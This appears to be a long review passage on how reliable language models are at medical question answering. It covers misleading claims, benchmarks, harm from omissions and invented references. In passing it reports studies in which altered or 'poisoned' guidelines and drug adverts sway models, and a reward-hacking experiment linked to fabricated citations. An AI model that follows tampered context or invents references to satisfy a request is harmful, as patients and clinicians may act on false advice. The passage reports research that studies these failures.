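A false claim can mislead a model even without supporting evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the effects of a fabricated clinical claim and a bare assertion that a particular option was correct, using the same 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. The two other models tested were also more susceptible to the assertion.

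The effect of an assertion depended heavily on its claimed source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when no source was given, and only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. A bare assertion in an exam question may look like an answer key, which would exaggerate its effect. But medical records contain similar assertions, such as a mistaken diagnosis that doctors copy from one note to the next until it reads like an established fact, with no evidence to check.

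Fabricated evidence and bare assertions also seem to act at different points in the model's reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of reasoning in which a small open model had reached the false answer without mentioning the claim it was given. They cut each chain off at various points, gave the model each partial chain with the same question but without the claim, and had it finish the reasoning 30 times. With fabricated evidence, the model typically became more likely than not to give the false answer about a third of the way through the chain. With a bare assertion, it reached that point nearly three quarters of the way through, which suggests that much of the reasoning was still sound when the assertion changed the conclusion.

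A clinician who reads only the final answer will often miss this influence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare assertion in 87% of its visible answers, and 61% of the answers that omitted it had adopted the wrong option.

### Long records and conversations

The kidney failure in the clinician's question could also be mentioned on page 40 of a patient's record or many turns earlier in a conversation. The model might then recommend the standard dose because that detail no longer influences its answer. Most of the evidence is consistent with this explanation, but it is indirect.

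In HealthContradict, both Meditron and Llama did best when the pages were short. In the guideline study, Zeng and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the revisions and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the length of the new recommendation roughly halved the odds that Qwen3-4B would fully adopt it. However, a long recommendation contains more to leave out, so this could happen even if the model read every part equally well.

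*Memory vs. Context?* tests the effect of distance separately from that of content by placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. About 100 words of this text made some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models less likely to use the statement, by up to 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. But in a mid-sized Pythia model, from an older family, the same amount of text raised use of the statement from 29% to 93%, so distance alone does not make every model less likely to use a statement.

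None of these tests used a patient's record or a long conversation. A direct test would be to move the sentence about kidney failure to different places in the same record and check whether the recommended dose changes.

### Should a model follow its context or resist it?

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this problem in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with reports of the clinical trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word or the name of an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The nine models tested included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

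The models chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments more often without the trial reports than with them. When given the reports, they mostly answered as if the treatment were real. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little, and even then the altered treatments raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Some of the written reasoning showed partial awareness of the problem. One model reinterpreted a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another objected that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment, but such objections were rare.

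There is a good case for following the context even here. The questions ask what the given studies show, and the studies do show that the bowling ball worked. A tool for summarising trials is of no use if it changes surprising results. The made-up words strengthen the case, because the name of any drug approved after a model's cut-off will be equally unfamiliar to it. A model that rejected unknown treatments would reject every new one, as well as the guideline that replaced drug A with drug B, since a real revision contradicts what the model learned in training just as a false claim does.

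The argument for a model resisting the text it is given is that people act on the answers. A doctor who read that heroin improved a patient's outcomes would question the report before summarising it, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice may not be able to question the answer. The context can also contain text written to persuade. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

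Mo and colleagues argue that current models accept the text they are given too readily, though they do not propose a general rule. Their results support this for absurd treatments. A model that checked whether the text was plausible could reject mustard gas as a treatment without also rejecting new drugs, because its training data covers mustard gas but not the new drugs.

Judging a text by its plausibility is a weaker safeguard against the errors most likely to harm someone. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, 21 models had to choose between an authentic guideline and an altered copy. They chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the alteration was a missing drug warning, they chose it 61.7% of the time. A guideline with a warning removed contains no false sentence to detect, so the model would have to recall the warning and rely on that over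 the document.

Judging a claim by its source has similar limits. GPT-5.4 largely disregarded false assertions attributed to patients. This is sensible when a patient is guessing at a diagnosis, but the patient may be the only person who knows about an allergy. The stated source can also be wrong, because anyone can label a false claim as a guideline.

A model could avoid part of the dilemma by reporting the conflict. If the clinician pasted in the old letter, the chatbot could reply that the letter recommends drug A but that it has learned of a newer guideline recommending drug B, and suggest checking the dates. This answer would help the clinician whichever source was right, as long as the model recognised the conflict. HealthContradict and MedMisBench give no credit for such an answer, because their questions require the model to pick one side.

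## How often medical answers are wrong, and how much harm they could do

Published error rates for medical answers run from about 3% to 50%. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered 222 patient questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. An April 2026 audit in *BMJ Open* found half of 250 answers problematic. The two studies tested chatbots of roughly the same generation, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions and what the raters counted as an error.

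Researchers have graded chatbot answers with exam questions, ratings of possible harm, and checklists, and these methods can score the same answer differently. Suppose a chatbot correctly recommends drug B to the clinician, but at the full dose despite the patient's failing kidneys. The answer would be right on an exam question that tests only the choice of drug. A rater judging whether it could hurt someone would mark it wrong, and a rater using a checklist might give it half a mark.

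### Questions written to strain the chatbot

For the *BMJ Open* audit, researchers asked five free chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), an answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance, so an answer could lose marks for giving unproven claims the same weight as proven ones, even if it stated nothing false.

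Two experts in each field rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Half of the questions were closed, often with a single correct answer, and half were open-ended, usually asking for a list.

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
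|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (125 answers) | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Closed (125 answers) | 60% | 33% | 7% |

Open-ended questions produced problematic answers more often, but the larger difference was in how bad those answers were. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) gives the example "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The question assumes that healthy people should take supplements, and a chatbot that simply lists some has accepted that assumption. The chatbots rarely objected. They answered confidently with few caveats and declined only two of the 250 questions, although none produced a fully accurate reference list.

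The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) nevertheless described the audit as a real-world test. That description is partly fair, since a person who already believes in alternative cancer clinics may well ask which one is best. But most people with a health question don't start from such a belief, and the 50% figure is a poor guide to the answers they would get. Only a comparison with neutral versions of the same questions would show how much the wording raised that figure.

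The researchers probably raised the figure as well by picking subjects where misinformation is common. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where Eickhoff puts the share of problematic answers at roughly a quarter, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. A later test used 58 questions of the kind the public asks about vegetarian and vegan diets. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports that the five chatbots gave broadly useful information, but that each produced some potentially harmful content.

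Differences between the chatbots in the audit are less informative. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers, at 58%, and ChatGPT had 52%, a difference of three answers out of 50. Overall quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots. BMJ's press release gives 58% as Grok's share of *highly* problematic answers, which seems to be a mistake.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

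A chatbot can also harm a patient by omitting a test or treatment the patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that measures this, and they have since extended it to models from 2026. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities.

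For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test, starting a particular antibiotic or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should recommend the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the action is inappropriate, and recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings at either end of the scale mark errors that could do severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed, which keeps the reported rates down.

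In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer recommended withholding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended first giving her drugs to prevent another reaction, then giving the next infusion more slowly. Gemini's plan seems careful and includes close monitoring, so a non-specialist might not see anything wrong with it.

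Wu and colleagues scored 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across these systems, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. They also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

Doing nothing can only produce omissions, so a severe omission was possible in only 37% of cases. If about 80% of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, those omissions affected roughly 20% of all cases, or about half of the cases where one was possible. The best system made severe omissions in at most 8% of the cases where one was possible. The systems therefore differed widely, but even the worst was better than no advice.

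The rates still overstate what would happen in a clinic. The language model that graded the answers often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Such strictness is hard to avoid, and the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues describe the figures as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of real events. The cases are also harder than most, because a doctor had already asked a specialist for help with each one.

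An omission is usually not a hallucination. An answer that fails to recommend a kidney test may contain only true statements and genuine references, so checking them would not reveal the danger. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one. Their harm rates therefore measure something largely different from the hallucination rates in tests such as AA-Omniscience, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

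For each case, specialists approved ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. All the models did worse on the altered cases, although the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

### Doctors as the comparison

Doctors also leave things out, so a chatbot's error rate alone does not show whether using it would help or harm patients. Wu and colleagues gave cases from the benchmark to 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between doctors, and the team scored the doctors' plans the same way as the models' answers.

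Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems did alone, partly because they often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. When they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. If they had included everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 actually did, so the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's answers each included something the other missed.

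This does not show that GPT-5.4 is safer than a doctor. Plans score higher when they cover everything, and a busy doctor is more likely than a chatbot to leave an obvious step unwritten. Both were told to give complete answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The cases were also difficult enough that generalists had referred them. The improvement among doctors who used AI is better evidence because it compares doctors with doctors, but it was measured in written plans, not patient outcomes.

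*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, found a larger advantage for chatbots. It reports that 17.3% of experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. Raters considered about 10% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, and just under 3% of the chatbots'. "Incorrect" included missing key information, which again favours fuller answers. The chatbots included ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so the result is dated, but it shows that a 5% error rate can be lower than that of experts.

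### Models alone and people using them

The experts in these studies knew which details of a case mattered, but a patient may not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

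Each participant read a description of a patient and was asked what kind of care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions might be responsible. The ten descriptions covered problems from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Data collection ran from August to October 2024.

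When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

Part of this loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, and when they failed to, it was often because participants had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the conditions the models had suggested. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were correct. About 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct, which is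 only slightly better.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between 94.9% for the models alone and 34.5% for people using them, because it did not penalise wrong conditions. A longer list is more likely to include a correct condition, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The question about care is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick one of five options. The models alone answered it correctly 56.3% of the time and people using them less than 44.2% of the time, a much smaller gap. The chatbot users did about as well as the control group.

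In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people were better at naming the condition when they used online searches or their own judgment than when they used a chatbot. The experiment found no significant difference in how well they decided whether to go to hospital, which probably matters more, so it only partly supports the claim on the project page that people are better off without a chatbot. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

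Small changes in wording could still lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using those models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their results on individual descriptions were unrelated to the human results.

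We don't know how far this applies to chatbots released since 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with them on the same scale. The doctors who used GPT-5.4 in 2026 benefited from it, although they too left out much of its good advice. A better model and a trained user seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

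### General chatbots against clinical tools

Doctors can also use tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared these two with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 items from OpenAI's HealthBench test.

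| System | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The general models also did better on 100 queries drawn from questions doctors had asked language models. The clinical tools did about as well on these as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

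*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The journal's reviewers had already objected that general models learn the answers to public tests such as MedQA during training, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. Three doctors judged each answer to these queries without knowing which system had produced it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found this the most compelling part of the study, but thought the ranking method favoured general models because they write more fluently.

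OpenEvidence called for the paper to be retracted. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their interests as the rules required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

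The NOHARM results are useful here because they also favour clinical tools, even though several of the study's authors have consulted for Google, which sells a general model. The four clinical tools tested had the lowest rates of severe error. Both results could be right. NOHARM mainly penalises missing steps, and developers have probably already instructed clinical tools to be thorough. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for a complete answer, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though they stayed ahead as a group. HealthBench also gives marks for communication, where a fluent general model has an advantage.

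Adam Rodman, a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The studies don't directly test this approach, but they give good reason to distrust any claim that one kind of system is safer in general.

### What scores for newer models measure

Models have improved quickly at applying guidelines. In one test, researchers wrote 201 clinical scenarios from 43 guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. They asked 17 models which drugs to prescribe and scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missing and extra drugs. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) scored 32.1%, GPT-4 Turbo (the best 2023 model) scored 45.7%, and o1-preview (2024) scored 73.0%. Supplying the current guideline raised the scores of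 the most recent models. Even the best models did worse on patients with several conditions and occasionally suggested dangerous treatments.

For models released since mid-2026, most of the published evidence consists of benchmark scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI created HealthBench's 5,000 realistic conversations with 262 doctors from 60 countries. GPT-4.1 marks the answers against the doctors' criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication and whether the model followed instructions. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests tasks that clinicians do at work. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that doctors were deliberately looking for weaknesses in about a third of the test's examples, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented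 by a factor of 3.5.

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, according to the software company Vellum, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for Fable 5.1. These scores are adjusted for length so that a model can't gain marks by writing more. The lead over Fable 5 is too small to mean much, particularly as OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench results in September 2026 because of a misconfigured test.

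An accurate and safe answer loses marks if it is unclear or fails to ask for a missing detail, so a score of 63.4% does not mean that 36.6% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists escalation (telling people when to seek care) among the qualities these tests assess. A single score can't show whether a model lost marks for failing to send someone to hospital or for using too much jargon.

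Even two HealthBench scores may not be comparable. In the *Nature Medicine* study by Oermann's team, GPT-5.2 scored 88. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists the later GPT-5.6 preview at about 57. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse. The study used 500 of the 5,000 items and a panel of three AI models as graders, while the later figure is adjusted for length.

The same models can rank in opposite orders on different medical tests. On a health index compiled by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61, followed by Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. Astra trails Fable 5.1 by six points on this index but led it by nearly seven on HealthBench Professional. Neither test gives a rate of harmful answers. NOHARM does, but its main tests took place in May and June 2026, before Astra's release.

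### One case of poisoning

Most of this evidence concerns potential harm, and published cases of actual harm are rare. In August 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report on a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago but is now very unusual.

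The case shows that a person can be seriously harmed after consulting a chatbot. It is weaker evidence of what the chatbot did, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and had no specific health warning, which makes the man's account plausible. But bromide can reasonably replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, and he may have mistaken an answer about one of those uses for advice about food. He might also have reached the same conclusion from a web search.

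One case can't show how often harm occurs either, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Having few such reports doesn't show that harm is rare. Doctors could trace this man's illness to an unusual chemical and then to his reason for taking it. But if a chatbot fails to mention a blood test and a patient's cancer goes unnoticed for six months, doctors have no unusual chemical to find, and the patient may never connect the delay with the chatbot. Omissions account for most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and they are the kind of error least likely to lead to a case report.

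## Whether web search stops chatbots inventing references

In tests of recent versions of ChatGPT with web search available, the share of references that researchers could not trace ranged from none to a third. A chatbot with search could avoid inventing references by copying each one from a page it has found. An invented reference should also be easier to catch than a missing blood test, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists.

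### How a reference gets invented

Without search, a model writes a reference one token at a time, and some parts are much easier to predict than others. If the clinician asks for a trial of drug B, the title will almost certainly name the drug and the infection, and the journal will probably be one of the few that publish such trials. The model can also supply surnames that often appear in texts about the infection. But it has no rule for working out the page numbers or the two identifiers that most medical papers carry. The DOI (digital object identifier) works as a permanent web link, and the PMID is the paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Page numbers and identifiers are arbitrary facts of the kind OpenAI's theorem covers, and a model that has not learned them can still produce digits in the right format.

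The errors in real answers fit this account. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot 70 questions based on four orthopaedic guidelines, five times each, and checked its 2,736 references against PubMed. The PMID was wrong in 37% of the references and the year in only 7%. Some titles combined those of two similarly named studies, and some author lists included people who had worked on related studies. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too, as one would expect if each part depends on what the model has already written. Papers with distinctive titles and authors seemed to be cited correctly more often.

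A reader who checks only that a reference's link works can miss that the reference is invented. In June 2025 Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write six literature reviews on mental health. They could not trace 35 of its 176 references. Of the untraceable references, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real but unrelated paper.

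### Rare topics and long lists

GPT-4o invented references far more often for the less studied disorders. The share of references that could not be traced was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. For binge eating disorder, narrowing the subject to digital treatments raised the share from 17% to 46%.

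It did not do so for body dysmorphic disorder, where the share was 24% in the narrow review and 32% in the general one, even though very few trials of digital treatments exist. One possible reason is that GPT-4o gave only 17 references in that review, although the prompt asked for at least 20. Each figure comes from a single review, so another attempt might have produced a different result.

Error rates in newer models also vary widely by topic and model. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested three models on topics in intensive care for brain injury and disease. GPT-5.3 made errors in 20% of its references on temperature management and in all of its references on multimodal monitoring. Grok-4 made no errors on one topic but erred in every reference on another. Overall, 27% of GPT-5.3's references were fabricated, compared with 50% of Grok-4's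 and 8% of DeepSeek-V3's. A rate measured on one topic or model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

The length of the list matters because a model can run out of real papers. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, with search available, against PubMed and three specialised AI tools on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. No tool invented references when asked for ten at a time. The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5 for lists as long as those in published systematic reviews, from 11 to 22 references. Ten of the 59 references were untraceable, all after the eleventh place in a list.

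Only 15 references in the four lists came after the eleventh place, and ChatGPT-5 invented ten of them. Nine of those ten were in the longest list, which was on an emerging topic. In a list of 14 on an established topic, the last three were real. Asking for a longer list therefore seems to increase invented references most when little has been published on the topic, though the longer requests also excluded review articles, which may have made real papers harder to find.

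Asking for a set number of references can also lead a model to repeat sources. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, asked ChatGPT-5.3 for three references on each of 15 steps in treating a broken bone that has pierced the skin. Of the 45 references, 11 were correct in every detail, but eight of those were the same review article, given for eight different steps. Counting each source once, only four of 36 were fully correct.

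In an experiment on reward hacking, Naboulsi also found that asking for citations increased fabrication. A clinician who asks for "any good trials" may therefore get a more reliable list than one who asks for ten, although none of these studies tested open-ended requests like this.

### How the studies compare

Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, put 203 questions from an American examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons to GPT-5 and asked for one reference with each answer. They checked whether the references existed and supported the answers for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the 159 right ones. Half of the references for wrong answers were fabricated or misused, compared with 16% of those for right answers.

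| Model and subject | Web search | References | Fabricated | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mental health | Not stated | 176 | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5, orthopaedic examination | Not stated | 88 | 33%, including misused references | Not measured |
| ChatGPT-5, orthopaedic guidelines | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5, cardiology, up to ten references | Available, use not recorded | 154 | 0% | Not reported |
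| ChatGPT-5, cardiology, longer lists | Available, use not recorded | 59 | 17% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-5.3, open fractures | Enabled, use not recorded | 45 | 33% | 24% |

The examination figure is too high for the whole test because wrong answers made up half of the sample but only 22% of the examination. Weighting right and wrong answers by their shares of the examination gives about 23%. References to clinical guidelines were the least reliable, with five of 12 fabricated or misused. That is a very small sample, but a clinician looking for the current recommendation is especially likely to need a guideline.

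The researchers also used different definitions of fabrication. Di Febo's team counted only references they could not trace to any source. Bernstein and colleagues also counted papers missing from PubMed. Kutluay and Kondil had asked for articles indexed in PubMed, so their 15 failures include books and guidelines that may well exist. The 33% for open fractures is therefore an upper limit on the share of invented works, and the gap between it and the cardiology result is smaller than it looks.

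"Fully correct" is a much stricter test, because one wrong page number is enough to fail it. Readers can often find the intended paper despite such an error, but few reference lists are free of them. In the study of orthopaedic guidelines, only 28 of 350 answers (8%) had no error in any reference.

In their *BMJ Open* audit of five free chatbots, Tiller and colleagues used a different measure, the completeness of the references. They report a median score of 40%, with the middle half of the scores between 20% and 67%. According to Eickhoff, the researchers asked for ten references in each of 25 attempts. The errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to invented papers, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of the papers were invented.

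A chatbot can also invent few references simply because it cites few. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. ChatGPT gave some for every question, and between 18% and 50% of them were fabricated.

### The case that search largely solves the problem

With web search, a model can copy a PMID from a page in its context instead of producing it from its weights, and it can find papers published after its cut-off. The cardiology study is the best evidence that this works in practice. ChatGPT-5's short lists contained no invented papers, and three experts who didn't know which tool had produced the references rated 90% of them as relevant, a higher share than for PubMed searches or any of the other AI tools.

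Earlier models without search did much worse. Linardon and colleagues cite a study of short literature reviews on 42 topics in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so better training could account for part of the improvement since then. Kutluay and Kondil describe a more direct comparison, in which Pastucha and colleagues checked 1,947 references on ear, nose and throat medicine from six chatbot versions. The versions with search did better than those without, but even the best was less than 60% accurate.

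The source a chatbot searches also matters. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* compared GPT-based chatbots on questions about cancer. False statements appeared in 39% of answers without retrieval, 18% with Google results and 2% with text from a curated cancer information service. The study did not count false references.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links given by ten systems with search, mostly based on models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system. The true rates could be lower, because some of these pages may have existed without being archived.

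Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary search systems. The difference came entirely from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either agent's design.

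In a second test, three newer models were relatively weak on medicine. The share of healthcare links that were dead was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that had since disappeared. But software can easily find dead links, and when the three models could call a link checker and correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each.

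Web search works better in some products than in others. In March 2026, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues asked four free chatbots, in Italian, for ten articles on each of three health topics, and made each request three times (*Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, 2026). Perplexity, which is built around web search, supplied only 11 exact matches out of 90 requested, while Grok supplied 71 and ChatGPT, running the old GPT-4o, supplied 46. Perplexity often listed other kinds of source instead of articles, so many of its failures were not invented references. However, it did invent some in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, as did every other tool tested except OpenEvidence.

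### The case that search moves the error

A chatbot can cite a real paper, with the correct title and a working link, that does not support its claim. This would happen if the trial that favoured drug B excluded patients with failing kidneys and the chatbot cited it as evidence for the half dose.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, looked for this kind of error in reports by 14 models working as research agents. The team, from the consultancy PwC, checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. They used language models for the last two checks. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

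GPT-5.4 shows the contrast most clearly. Its links worked 100.0% of the time and 94% of its pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. It would score almost perfectly in a study that checked only whether sources exist and are on topic. This limits what we can conclude from the open-fracture test, in which all 30 traceable papers were relevant to their topics, and from the high relevance ratings in cardiology, because neither study checked whether a paper supported a particular statement.

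When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that a model with two sources makes fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

The method may also exaggerate the failures. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every preceding uncited sentence, including any the citation was not meant to cover. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it marked the claim as unsupported. So the 39% to 77% range is better evidence of a large gap between relevance and support than of the exact rate at which models misuse papers.

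A conclusion can also overstate the evidence even when its citation supports part of it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured this in seven systems, several based on models from the second half of 2026. Their software identified each report's main conclusions and gathered evidence for and against them from all the documents the report cited. A judge model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. Depending on the set of questions, it found material overstatement in 23% to 32% of conclusions by two GPT-5.6 systems, 45% to 54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research.

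Typical errors included turning a result from a particular setting into a general rule and combining separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. These judgments are partly subjective. A human annotator who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed with 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

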